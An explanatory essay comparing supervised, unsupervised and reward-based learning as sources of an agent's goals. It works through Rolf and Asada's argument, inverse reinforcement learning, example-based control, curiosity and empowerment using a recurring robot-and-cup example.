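# Which learning signal can tell goals from non-goals: supervised, unsupervised and reward-based learning compared

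## What separates a goal from a non-goal, and which signals could a learner use?

A goal is a state of the world that an agent tries to bring about. An agent here is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as an animal, a person, a robot or a computer program. Psychologists use goals to explain why people keep at a task, and neuroscientists use them to explain how the brain steers movement. Engineers build goals into machines, such as the set speed of a motor controller or the destination address of a route planner. The designer of such a machine usually supplies the goal by deciding which variable counts, for example the position of a robot's hand, and which value the machine should aim for at a given moment.

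An agent without such a designer must get its goals some other way. Any agent can bring about many more states than it aims at. Someone at a kitchen table could spill the salt, stack the plates or turn the chairs to the wall, but will usually try to do none of these. The robotics researchers Rolf and Asada (2014) study how a machine that starts with no goals could develop its own. In *Where do goals come from?*, they asked what kind of information could lead an agent to treat some states as goals and others as non-goals, which they called the biggest open question about goals. They compared the three basic kinds of signal from which machines learn and chose reward, a number that expresses how good an outcome is for the learner.

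### The definition of a goal

Rolf and Asada define a goal as a set of equivalent world states that an agent, in a certain situation, desires to achieve through its own action. For example, suppose a robot works in a room with a lamp, a cup and a door. In 100 observations, it finds the lamp on 60 times, the cup full 30 times and the door shut 10 times, with exactly one of these true each time. The robot can bring about any of the three outcomes, but its designer intends it to want the full cup.

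Many different states of the room satisfy the goal "the cup is full". The air may be warm or cold and the handle may point left or right, but these states are equivalent because the differences do not matter for this goal. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) formalizes this idea by defining a goal g as a preference relation. The relation A ≽ B with respect to g means that the agent finds A at least as desirable as B, where A and B are probability distributions over whole sequences of observations and actions. Two distributions are equivalent when each is at least as desirable as the other, so all possible distributions fall into separate classes. Rolf and Asada's goal corresponds to the single class the agent wants. The 2025 definition also ranks the other classes, so a half-full cup can lie between an empty one and a full one, and moving between classes counts as progress or as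 a step back.

Goals are temporary because they depend on the situation. A full cup may be the robot's goal when its owner sits down at the table, but not at night. Rolf and Asada use the term goal-detection for the mechanism that identifies the current goal from the context. They allow each system within an agent only one active goal at a time, but a system that plans the day and a system that moves the arm can each have their own.

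"Through its own action" introduces a second mechanism, self-detection, by which the agent detects the effect of its action. The agent compares the goal with this effect, never with the action itself. Someone whose goal is to have a sandwich must be able to tell whether there is now a sandwich. Similarly, the robot needs some measure of how full the cup is, in the same terms as its goal.

Desire separates a goal from a non-goal. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, a review from psychology, likewise describe goals as representations of future states that an agent is motivated to realise. Desire alone may not be enough, however. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, emphasise that goals control rational behaviour, whereas a desire may never affect behaviour and a habit may not be rational. On that view, a person who longs to run the Boston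 marathon but never trains has a desire but no goal. Rolf and Asada's wording does not settle this case, because it requires a desire and the power to act on it but leaves open whether the agent acts.

### Affordances, wishes and improvement

Three related ideas fall outside the definition. The first is an affordance, which is something an agent could do in a situation, whether or not it wants to. A surface that will bear one's weight is "standonable" even for someone who prefers to sit. *What can I do here?* (2020) defines a learning agent's affordances relative to an intent, which is a description of the states that should follow an action. The affordance is the set of situations and actions in which the intended result comes about closely enough. In a simple grid world, an agent that intends to move left can do so from many cells, but not from those next to the left wall. One can compute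 this set for any intent, but the computation does not show which intents an agent should have. The robot in the room could light the lamp, fill the cup or shut the door, so all three are affordances, and a complete list of them would not show that the designer prefers the full cup.

A wish is like a goal in that the agent desires a certain state, but it is not a goal because the agent's own actions cannot bring that state about. Rolf and Asada's example is wishing for a sunny day.

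Open-ended improvement is a non-goal for a different reason: it has no point of completion. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, illustrate this with a telephone directory. A person looking for "Adam Smith" can stop on seeing the name, without checking any other entry, but a person looking for the better of two alternatives has to examine both. Similarly, a full cup can be recognised on its own, while "as much water as possible" can only be judged by comparison. Rolf and Asada explicitly exclude increasing one's reward from goals in the narrow sense. This departs from much of reinforcement learning, where the reward hypothesis identifies an agent's goal with maximising accumulated reward. It also means that reward can at most be a source from which goals are derived, and that a further step is needed to get from a number to increase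 to a state to reach. Rolf and Asada's method for that step is Latent Goal Analysis.

### The three learning signals

Supervised, unsupervised and reward-based learning differ in the information the learner receives at each step and in the error that learning reduces. Neuroscientists use the same division. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) cites a 1999 hypothesis that places supervised learning in the cerebellum, unsupervised learning in the cortex and reward-based learning in the basal ganglia, and adds that the brain probably combines them in various ways throughout.

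In supervised learning, the learner receives an input x and the correct output y. It produces its own answer h(x), and a loss function measures how far h(x) is from y. For categories, the loss is usually 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one; for quantities, it is usually the squared difference (y − h(x))². The learner looks for the rule h with the smallest average loss. In the robot's room, an input might be "owner at the table, cup empty" and the correct output "cup full". If the robot answers "lamp on", its loss is 1, and if it answers "cup full", its loss is 0. After enough examples, the robot can name the designer's target in new situations, because someone who already knew the target put it in the examples.

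An unsupervised learner receives only inputs. It builds a model of how often things occur, or of what follows what, and reduces the misfit between the model and the data. One common measure of misfit is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to what then occurred. A robot that first gives the lamp, the cup and the door one third each has a misfit of about 1.10 on its 100 observations. Once it has learned the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the misfit is about 0.90, and no other set of three probabilities does better on these data. The robot would have learned the same proportions from these observations even if the designer had intended the shut door to be its goal. A rule for choosing the goal from these proportions could select the lamp as the most frequent state or the door as the rarest.

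With a reward signal, the learner acts and then receives a number. Barto and Dietterich compare this to walking around with a mobile phone in an area of poor reception. The signal strength shows how good the reception is where the caller is standing, but not where it is good or which direction to walk, so the caller has to try several places. If R(x) is the reward for choosing x, and x* is the best choice, the error is the shortfall R(x*) − R(x). The learner cannot measure this shortfall because that would require knowing x*.

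Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for filling the cup and 0 for anything else. If it chooses among the three outcomes with equal probability, its expected reward is one third, a shortfall of two thirds from the maximum. If it copies the frequencies it has observed, it fills the cup 30 times in 100, and the shortfall is 0.7. If it always produces the most common state, the lit lamp, the shortfall is 1. The shortfall is 0 only if the robot always fills the cup. It can learn to do this by trial and error without being told that the full cup is the goal, but someone has to have assigned the reward to the full cup.

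A label holds more information than a reward. The label "cup full" rules out both the lamp and the door, whereas a reward of 0 for the lamp leaves the cup and the door possible. Barto and Dietterich conclude that one can always turn a supervised task into a reward task by rewarding small losses, but that there is no general way to do the reverse.

Rewards also tend to arrive late. To fill the cup the robot must first fetch a jug, and fetching the jug earns nothing. Reinforcement learning, the field that studies learning from reward, deals with this through two further notions. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions in each situation. A value function is a learned estimate of the total future reward to expect from a situation or an action. In its usual form the value of a situation s is

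V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, E stands for the expected amount, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Let γ be 0.9, and let the robot's task end once the cup is full. With the jug in hand the robot is one action away from a reward of 1, so the value is 1. With the jug still on the shelf it needs two actions, and the value is 0.9. Both figures assume a policy of fetching and pouring. Under a policy of putting the jug back on the shelf for good, both values would be 0. Rolf and Asada allow goals to rest either on rewards or on values, so a state such as "jug in hand" can become a goal although it earns nothing by itself.

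### The argument of 2014

Rolf and Asada's reasoning takes up a single paragraph of their paper. As premises and a conclusion it runs as follows.

1. There are three basic kinds of learning signal: supervised, unsupervised, and reward or cost.
2. A supervised signal needs a teacher, and the teacher would have to be outside the agent. It therefore cannot explain how an agent develops goals autonomously.
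3. An unsupervised signal consists of the statistics of the input, and these carry no information about desire or value.
4. A reward signal expresses value in its most primitive form.
5. Therefore reward is the suitable signal, and goals are abstractions of world states that the agent associates with reward.

All three verdicts are hedged with "seems". Much of the argument works by elimination, so it depends on the first premise listing every kind of signal and on those kinds not overlapping. The fourth premise is independent of the eliminations. It could be true even if labels or statistics were more useful than Rolf and Asada thought, and reward could fail to determine one particular goal even if both eliminations succeeded. Rolf and Asada use "reward" broadly, to include reward that comes from food or other people and reward that the agent computes internally, as when it finds information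 rewarding for its own sake.

They ask how an agent acquires its own goals without being told what to do, and leave aside how it learns about the goals of others, for instance by imitation. They grant that people do learn goals socially, and deny only that such learning could be the core mechanism by which an individual develops goals. A child who takes up a parent's goal is therefore not a counterexample to the premise about teachers. The part of that premise that places the teacher outside the learner is less secure. *Brain Network Architecture* (2016), on human learning, points out that the instructor can be another person or a different part of the same brain. In the second case, the teaching signal comes from elsewhere in the animal's own brain.

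Rolf and Crook's later paper, *What if*, connects instruction with the reward account. It considers household robots that form new goals in two ways. A robot may predict which state would have the highest value and aim for it, as when it bakes a cake because it expects the cake to please its owner. Or a person may give it an instruction, which supplies a candidate goal that the robot adopts only if it finds the goal valuable. Obedience can itself be one of the things the robot values.

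### Desire, representation and choice

Asking where an agent's goals come from can mean at least three things: what makes it desire a state, how it represents that state, and how it picks one goal to pursue now. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) separates these questions in a framework for robots that learn without a fixed task. A purpose is what the designer or user wants, for example fruit sorted into containers. A desire is the robot's internal version of the purpose, in a form that does not depend on any particular room. A state-goal is what would satisfy the desire in a given place, such as pears in one container and bananas in another. The robot can fail at either step: it may acquire the wrong desire, or it may have the right desire but not know which state of this room would satisfy it. It may also have several desires at once, such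 as sorted fruit and a charged battery, and need a way to choose between them.

Molinaro and Collins distinguish how goals acquire their values from the policy that selects among them. They warn that the theory can become somewhat circular, because goals in turn influence what an agent finds rewarding. Rolf and Asada assign the choice of goal to goal-detection. In their example, the full cup becomes the active goal when the owner sits down.

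Representing a goal is another separate ability. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, formalises a goal as a compact code paired with a function that measures progress towards it. The robot in the room could hold such a pair for the lamp, the cup and the door, and recognise and pursue each on request, without preferring any. It might well learn the codes from its camera images alone, by sorting them into three groups. That would show that unsupervised learning can produce representations of goals, but it would not affect premise 3, which concerns only desire.

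## Can a teacher's examples tell a learner what to want?

The robot can learn from labels that the full cup is a goal, but only because its designer already knew which state to label. If someone taught the designer to prefer full cups, that earlier teacher must also have known which state was the goal. The chain of teachers either has no beginning or begins with someone who could distinguish goals from non-goals without being taught. Teaching therefore cannot explain how the distinction first arose.

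Teaching may still pass goals on, just as every child today learns words from speakers even though nobody can have learned the first words that way. Rolf and Asada accept this, but they also hold that social learning is not the core mechanism in any individual. The chain-of-teachers argument does not establish that stronger claim, because it requires only one untaught goal somewhere along the chain. A child might start with a few untaught goals, such as food and comfort, and learn nearly all the others from the people around it. How much a learner can take from others depends on what it can learn by watching them.

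### Copying actions and inferring rewards

The simplest way to learn from a demonstration is to copy it. In behavioural cloning, the learner receives pairs of situations and actions and treats each action as the correct output for its situation. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods for inferring preferences from behaviour, Rawat and Rust (2026) class this as supervised learning and note that it does not assume the demonstrator acts optimally. Suppose the designer sees an empty cup, takes the jug from the shelf, carries it to the table and pours. The robot learns to take the jug when it is on the shelf, go to the table when holding the jug, and pour when standing at the table.

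The robot will now fill cups, but it has only the designer's behaviour, not the designer's goal. None of these pairs includes a full cup, and the robot never compares the result of its actions with anything. If the owner moves the jug to a cupboard, no pair fits the new situation, and the robot has no reason to open the cupboard rather than light the lamp.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner looks for a reward function that would make the teacher's actions a good choice, rather than copying those actions. It can then work out how to earn that reward in other situations. For example, a robot that inferred a reward for full cups would have a reason to look in the cupboard.

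Economists use closely related methods to predict how people will respond to policies that no government has tried. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The tax had varied little, so the researchers could not tell directly from past sales what buyers would do under a lower tax. They estimated what car owners prefer and used those estimates to calculate their choices under other tax rates. The largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. The system inferred travellers' preferences about traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery from 110 million trips, so travellers did not have to state these preferences or even be able to describe them. Its reward function had 360 million parameters, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

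### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell introduced the method and identified a difficulty they called degeneracy: many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. If the designer always fills the cup, the rewards for the cup, the lamp and the door could be 1, 0 and 0, but also 10, 9 and 9, or 5, 4 and −2. They could even all be 0, since every action is then equally good. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. With rewards between 0 and 1, this gives 1 for the cup and 0 for the lamp and the door.

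A demonstrator whose choices vary reveals more. A common model assumes that people choose an option a with probability proportional to exp(R(a)), so better options are more likely but not certain. Suppose that on 100 evenings the designer fills the cup 80 times, lights the lamp 15 times and shuts the door 5 times. The cup's reward then exceeds the door's by ln(80/5), or about 2.77, and the lamp's exceeds the door's by ln(15/5), or about 1.10. The choices determine only these differences, because adding 7 to all three rewards would leave the probabilities unchanged. The usual solution, according to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), is to add a restriction, such as fixing the reward of one action. If the door's reward is set to 0, the lamp's is 1.10 and the cup's is 2.77.

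This kind of ambiguity is harmless for goals, because the full cup ranks first whatever constant we add. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, distinguish it from two more serious kinds. One arises when the observer has seen too few situations. If the designer always fills the cup by emptying the jug, a desire for an empty jug explains the behaviour just as well as a desire for a full cup. The observer can tell the two desires apart by watching the designer in a room with a tap and no jug, where only a designer who wants a full cup has a reason to turn on the tap.

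The other kind remains however many rooms the observer sees. Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which is the procedure that turns the reward function into a policy and includes all of the agent's mistakes. The observer sees only the policy p(R). For every planner there is an opposite planner −p, defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R). It follows that

(−p)(−R) = p(R).

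In the robot's room, take a competent robot that wants the cup full. It assigns 1 to a full cup and −1 to an empty one, and chooses the action with the highest reward. Another robot wants the cup empty, so it assigns −1 to a full cup and 1 to an empty one. But this robot is perfectly mistaken, and always chooses the action with the lowest reward. Both robots fill the cup. They would also both turn on the tap in the other room, because the mistaken robot reverses every choice it makes. Armstrong and Mindermann construct further pairs of this sort, which in the robot's room would look like this:

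| What the robot wants | How it chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A full cup | Takes the best option | Fills the cup |
| An empty cup | Takes the worst option | Fills the cup |
| Nothing | Pours regardless of any reward | Fills the cup |
| To make exactly the movements it makes | Takes the best movement at each step | Fills the cup |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the last three explanations can't be rejected as needlessly complicated if complexity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Every explanation has to contain enough information to generate the behaviour. The explanations in which the robot wants nothing or wants its own movements add little to that, so they are close to the shortest possible. The perfectly mistaken robot needs only two more minus signs than the competent one. The argument does assume a reasonable programming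 language, since one could invent a language in which the correct explanation is written as a single letter.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a sensible desire or a mistake, and that observation alone cannot supply them. People evidently share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone has acted irrationally. Someone watching the designer pour water will assume the designer is competent enough to get what he or she wants, and will usually be right.

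A wrong assumption about human behaviour can still lead to a wrong reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most methods treat people as indifferent to risk and as discounting the future at a constant rate, although psychological studies contradict both assumptions. They think no model of human behaviour will ever be free of such errors. Because a false reward function can still produce the right actions, these errors may not matter to an engineer who only wants a robot to act like the demonstrator, but they matter a great deal to anyone trying to learn what the demonstrator wanted.

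Demonstrators may also still be finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who tries many genres of film before discovering a love of thrillers. They prove that if all an observer knows is that the viewer's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero over time, the observer can at best learn which choice is optimal, not how much the viewer likes the others. The observer can learn this simply by assuming that the viewer's latest choice is the best. This is fairly encouraging for learning goals, because an agent needs to know which state to aim at but does not need a full ranking of the rest.

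Even if the robot correctly infers what the designer wants, it has only learned a fact about the designer. A robot that knows the designer wants a full cup could use that knowledge to fill the cup or to keep it empty. In practice, an engineer makes the robot pursue the designer's goal by programming it to maximise the reward it has inferred.

### Showing the result instead of the actions

A teacher can also leave out the actions and show only the result. In *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) developed a method in which the user gives the robot examples of what the world looks like after the task is done, such as observations of an open drawer. The user does not have to show how to open the drawer or even know how a robot could do it.

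The robot collects its own experience and trains a classifier to tell actions that lead to success from other actions. From the classifier it calculates Q(s, a), the chance of later success after taking action a in situation s, with distant successes counting for less. This quantity satisfies

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) p(success | s) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, and γ is the discount from the definition of a value function. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses an equation of the same form, with a reward where p(success | s) stands here. The examples take the place of that reward. The classifier learns directly that the example states count as success, and for any other state it relies on its own estimate for the state that comes next. In this way the estimate spreads backwards from the open drawer to the hand on the handle and then to the hand approaching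 it. The robot then favours actions with a high Q.

Eysenbach and colleagues gave their robots 200 examples for each of seven manipulation tasks. The robots learned to pick objects out of a bin and to hammer in a nail, while none of the earlier methods tested made progress on either task. In another task, the size of the object changed on every attempt, so the robot could never reproduce a scene from its examples, but it still learned to reach the object. This comes close to Rolf and Asada's definition of a goal as a set of equivalent states, since the robot had learned which differences between scenes do not matter. The method failed when given complete expert demonstrations, presumably because it then treated every step as a success.

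Examples of success leave an ambiguity of their own. By Bayes' rule,

p(success | s) = p(s | success) × p(success) / p(s),

where p(s) is how often the user was in state s at all, which the robot does not know. Eysenbach and colleagues describe a person who usually tidies things onto a shelf at eye level, and a robot that mostly works near the floor. Suppose 90 percent of the examples show the high shelf and 10 percent the low one. If the person used the shelves in those same proportions, the examples give no reason to prefer either. But if the robot assumes that the person, like itself, spent 20 percent of the time at the high shelf and 80 percent at the low one, the ratios become 0.9/0.2 and 0.1/0.8, and the high shelf seems 36 times as good. One remedy is to plan for the worst case, which leads the robot to aim for many of the examples and not only the easiest ones to reach.

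Eysenbach and colleagues also prove, for problems with a limited number of states, that their method amounts to maximising a reward of (1 − γ) p(success | s), even though nobody writes this reward down. The examples determine which states the robot pursues, but it pursues them because the algorithm trains it to raise the chance of success. If the sign were reversed, the robot would learn from the same 200 examples to keep drawers shut.

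### How people take on the ends of others

People seem to acquire values from one another, even though no engineer has decided that they should pursue what they are shown. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) reviews the evidence from psychology and distinguishes ends, which a person values for their own sake, from means, which are useful only because they lead to something else. Someone who learns from a friend that a shop sells good bread has acquired a means, because they already wanted bread. To show that people acquire ends from each other, an experiment has to rule out the possibility that they only learned new means to ends they already had.

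Parkinson and colleagues studied a simpler form of learning in 2005. They showed rats a visual cue before giving them sugar water, and later paired the sugar water with a chemical that made the rats ill, so that it was no longer worth having. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue. They had evidently come to value the cue itself, an effect psychologists call conditioned reinforcement. Rigoli suggests that a child whose parents reward exam results with cake can likewise come to value exam success for its own sake. The parents provide a reward, not a label, so the example fits Rolf and Asada's account well.

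Learning by observation is harder to interpret. In 1963 Bandura and colleagues showed children a film of a person attacking a doll. Children who saw the attacker rewarded became more aggressive towards the doll than children who had seen no film, and those who saw the attacker punished became less aggressive. Rigoli argues that these children may have learned only which action leads to a reward they already wanted. But in a 1961 experiment, children imitated an attacker who was neither rewarded nor punished. Some of this imitation may have been automatic, and some may have been a way to bond with the attacker. Rigoli proposes that the children may also have inferred that the attacker wanted to damage the doll and adopted that goal as their own, which he calls imitative incentive learning.

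Several later experiments are consistent with this idea but don't establish it. Garvert and colleagues (2015) asked people to choose between small sums of money soon and larger sums later, first for themselves and then on behalf of someone else, who told them after each choice what he or she would have preferred. When they chose for themselves again, their preferences had moved towards the other person's, but the feedback could have acted as a reward. Najar and colleagues (2020) gave no such feedback and let people watch someone else choose between two cues that sometimes paid money. The observers came to favour the cues the other person had chosen, but they may have concluded that those cues paid better.

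The best evidence comes from Greer and Singer-Dudek (2008), who worked with children aged three to five. At first, giving the children plastic discs for correct answers did not improve their performance, so the children apparently did not value the discs. After they watched other children receive discs, the same discs did improve their performance. Rigoli considers this and similar studies the most convincing support for imitative incentive learning, because the children never saw the discs lead to anything else of value. A social motive is still possible, since a child may want a disc to be like the others. Only a few studies of this kind exist. But if Rigoli is right, watching others can lead a child to want something new for its own sake, without anyone rewarding the child or explaining what to want.

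Instructions are less certain to teach a learner what to want. Someone told to pursue an outcome may do so only for approval, and Rigoli knows of no experiment showing that instructions alone make people want an outcome for its own sake. If instructions do have this effect, he thinks they probably work by associating the outcome with approval or by revealing that the speaker wants it.

### Is there supervised learning in nature?

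Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton* that animals do not learn from labelled examples. He said they see what follows what and what their own actions lead to, but are never shown the correct action. His examples were infants, who wave their arms and move their eyes without anyone supplying the right movements, and squirrels, which learn about the world without going to school. He regards human schooling as an exception that should not be the basis for a theory. He was criticizing large language models, which learn from records of what people did in a given situation.

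Patel answered with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on cultural learning. Hunting seals in the Arctic involves many steps, from making bait to preparing the meat so that it is not poisonous, and no one could work them all out alone. Each generation has to imitate its elders and can then make small improvements. Sutton agreed, but called imitation a small addition to trial and error and to learning by prediction. By the end, they disagreed mainly about how much imitation matters.

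Neither side of this exchange says much about goals. In the seal hunt, the young hunter already wants to eat and learns from the elders how to get food. Sutton's example of infants is more relevant. He allowed that children may want to make the same sounds as the people around them, and denied only that anyone shows them how to move their mouths. As with the open drawer in Eysenbach and colleagues' experiments, the child has an example of the result and must find the movements by trial and error. Learners in nature may often have examples of results but rarely have labels for the actions that produce them.

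An animal may also be able to produce its own labels. Rolf and Asada point out that once an agent has goals and can detect the effects of its actions, it has a supervised signal without an outside teacher. Suppose an infant moves its arm at random and its hand lands on a toy. It can remember the movement and where its hand ended up, and later use that movement as the correct answer for how to get there. This would be supervised learning of a kind Sutton does not consider, and it fits the hypothesis that the cerebellum learns from teaching signals within the brain. But it doesn't teach the infant which places are worth reaching.

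Supervision can therefore transmit goals, clearly in machines and probably in children, and Rolf and Asada were right not to deny it. A second argument, besides the chain of teachers, supports their claim that goals cannot originate in supervision. The robot pursues the open drawer because its algorithm makes it pursue whatever the examples show, and a child who comes to want plastic discs by watching others must already be inclined to want what others want. A further label, "want what you are shown", could not create that inclination, because the learner would already need the inclination to act on the label.

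## Can patterns in experience tell a learner what to want?

Suppose two robots have watched the same room for the same 100 moments, but one wants the cup in it full and the other wants it empty. Both can work out how often the cup is full, what usually happens just before someone fills it, and how long the water lasts. Any calculation that uses only these observations gives both robots the same answer, so it can't explain why they want opposite things. The robots must differ in something other than what they have observed.

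Rolf and Asada give only one sentence to their claim that statistics carry no information about desire, but the example of the two robots provides an argument for it. The argument holds however much data there is and however clever the method, but it assumes that the robots have only watched. If they had been acting, the robot that wants full cups would have seen more of them, and an observer could guess its desire from its records. But the desire would then have shaped the data, so it could not have come from the data.

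### From frequencies to goals

It is still easy to write a rule that turns frequencies into a goal. The surprise of a state is −ln P, where P is the proportion of the time the state occurs. That makes 0.51 for the lit lamp, 1.20 for the full cup and 2.30 for the shut door. Besides seeking the most common state or the rarest, a robot could prefer some level of surprise in between, as psychologists have proposed that people do. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, a catalogue of rewards that an agent can compute for itself, give a formula for this preference in terms of prediction error. With surprise in place of error, and the constants set to 1, it becomes

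r = exp(−(surprise − m)²),

where m is the preferred level. The three rules give the following rewards, with m set to 1.20.

| Rule | Lit lamp | Full cup | Shut door | What the robot seeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seek the familiar (ln P) | −0.51 | −1.20 | −2.30 | The lit lamp |
| Seek the rare (−ln P) | 0.51 | 1.20 | 2.30 | The shut door |
| Seek surprise near 1.20 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.30 | The full cup |

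Neither of the simpler rules selects the full cup. The rule in the last row does, but only because m is 1.20, and a designer would pick that number only after deciding that the cup should be selected. Oudeyer and Kaplan say that relying on an engineer's intuition to set the threshold is a drawback. The 100 observations don't favour any of these rules over the others.

The rules also don't depend on what the states are. If the lamp and the cup swapped frequencies, the robot that seeks the familiar would fill the cup and the robot in the last row would light the lamp. Oudeyer and Kaplan build this into their definition of intrinsic motivation, which covers motivations that depend on comparing pieces of information, regardless of what the signals mean. The definition includes a drive to find surprises but not a drive to find food. A designer who wants a full cup whether full cups are common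 or rare cannot express that with such a rule.

The step from frequencies to goals resembles one that the philosopher David Hume questioned in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he noticed that writers on morality move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining how. Nobody has to think that the cup morally ought to be full, so the robot's case is closer to another of Hume's claims, that reasoning about facts never moves anyone to act unless they also want something. Both robots know that pouring fills the cup, but one has a reason to pour and the other to leave the jug alone, because they want different things.

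Philosophers still disagree about whether facts alone can imply moral obligations. John Searle argued in 1964 that some can, giving the example that someone who has promised to pay five dollars ought to pay it. If he is right, a robot that watched people making promises could work out what it ought to do, but it might still not want to do it. Some philosophers reply that nobody can sincerely accept an obligation without feeling some motivation to meet it. That would help a robot that had observed promises, but not one that had seen only lamps, cups and doors.

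### Curiosity and its opposite

Engineers have nevertheless built agents that pursue things without a score, a user or a teacher. In prediction-error curiosity, the agent predicts what its next action will lead to and earns a reward for being wrong:

r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖².

Here x is what the agent observes now, a is its action, f(x, a) is its prediction, and φ(x′) is a condensed description of what it observes next. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. They withheld the score. They also withheld the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the goal. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, a reward of 1 for every moment alive is enough to produce a high score.

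One version of the curious agent outscored random play in 75 percent of the Atari games. Another version discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. Breakout shows how curiosity can lead an agent to score points. Each brick the ball removes makes the remaining pattern more complicated and harder to predict, so the agent keeps hitting bricks. It tries not to lose its last life only because that would bring back the original wall, which it has seen many times and can easily predict.

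Burda and colleagues give much of the credit for these agents' success to the people who designed the games, since good designers lead players towards success by showing them new things. The agents' success therefore doesn't show that they found the point of each game in the patterns of play. Curiosity helps little when seeing new things doesn't go along with a higher score. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than random play.

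Curiosity also fails when something stays unpredictable. Suppose the robot's room has a television that shows one of 100 equally likely pictures at each press of a button. Every press brings a surprise of ln 100, or about 4.61, however long the robot has been watching. The surprise of lighting the lamp or filling the cup falls towards 0 as the robot learns what its actions do, so the robot would end up pressing the button for ever. Burda and colleagues put such a television in a maze, and their agents took far longer to learn the way to the goal, although some reached it eventually. According to *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), an agent rewarded for raw prediction error does no better than a random one in worlds like this. The oldest remedy is to reward learning progress, meaning a fall in error. This is a better choice of reward, but the designer still makes it.

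Designers could equally well reward an agent for predicting correctly. Oudeyer and Kaplan write the reward for novelty as C × error and the reward for familiarity as C / error, where C is a constant, and call the change a slight mathematical variation. They consider both plausible human motivations.

In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) tested agents with opposite rewards in the same environments. Each agent keeps a running estimate p of how often it encounters each state. One agent receives a reward of −ln p for the state it reaches, so it seeks surprises, while the other receives ln p and avoids them. In a maze where nothing moves, the agent that sought surprises found the goal, while the other stood still. In a field of randomly moving butterflies, the agent that avoided surprises caught the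 butterflies because they stop moving once caught, while the other left them alone. Much like the robots that disagree about the cup, these agents share a world and a learning algorithm but pursue different things because their rewards have opposite signs.

Hugessen and colleagues then let a program choose the sign from experience. The program picks one of the two rewards before each round and afterwards rates its choice by

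|H − H₀| / H₀,

where H is the entropy, or average surprise, of the states the agent visited, and H₀ is the entropy for an agent that acts at random. The program therefore favours whichever sign lets the agent change its level of surprise the most. It chose surprise in the maze and predictability in a large field, where the agent caught more than half of the butterflies without any reward for catching them. In a small field both signs changed the entropy by about the same amount, and the program settled on seeking surprise, which meant avoiding butterflies. In Space Invaders and Seaquest, agents trained on the score had about the same entropy as random ones, so controlling entropy had little to do with playing well.

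Choosing the sign in this way still relies on a designer, who decided that having a large effect is good. It also wouldn't lead the robot to the cup. If random behaviour produced the lit lamp, the full cup and the shut door equally often, H₀ would be 1.10, the highest possible value for three states. The robot could only lower this value, and could bring it to 0 by keeping the room in any one of the three states, so all three would receive the same rating of 1.

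Curiosity might lead the robot to fill the cup several times, but the robot would stop once it could predict the result. This is another reason why curiosity would not give it the goal of a full cup. *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning* (Baldassarre, 2019), a review of the psychology and robotics of curiosity, distinguishes curiosity from hunger in this way. Hunger returns whenever the body runs short of food, whereas interest in a particular piece of knowledge tends to disappear for good once the animal has acquired it. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* also does not count agents that seek only novelty or surprise as having goals, because they never represent a state to be reached.

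### Empowerment and skill discovery

Another family of methods rewards an agent for what it is able to bring about. Empowerment measures how much the agent's actions can influence what it observes later:

E = max I(A; S′).

A is the agent's next action or sequence of actions, and S′ is what it observes afterwards. I is their mutual information, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is taken over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose A. If every action has only one possible result, E is the logarithm of the number of different results.

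With the jug on the shelf, the robot's next action can light the lamp, shut the door, take the jug or leave everything as it is. These are four possible results, so its empowerment is ln 4, or 1.39. With the jug in hand, it can light the lamp, shut the door, fill the cup, put the jug back or do nothing, so its empowerment is ln 5, or 1.61. A robot that maximises empowerment would pick up the jug. If it can't empty the cup again, it would then stand there holding the jug, because pouring would leave it with one option fewer. A robot that minimises empowerment would look for a place where its actions made no difference, such as a locked cupboard.

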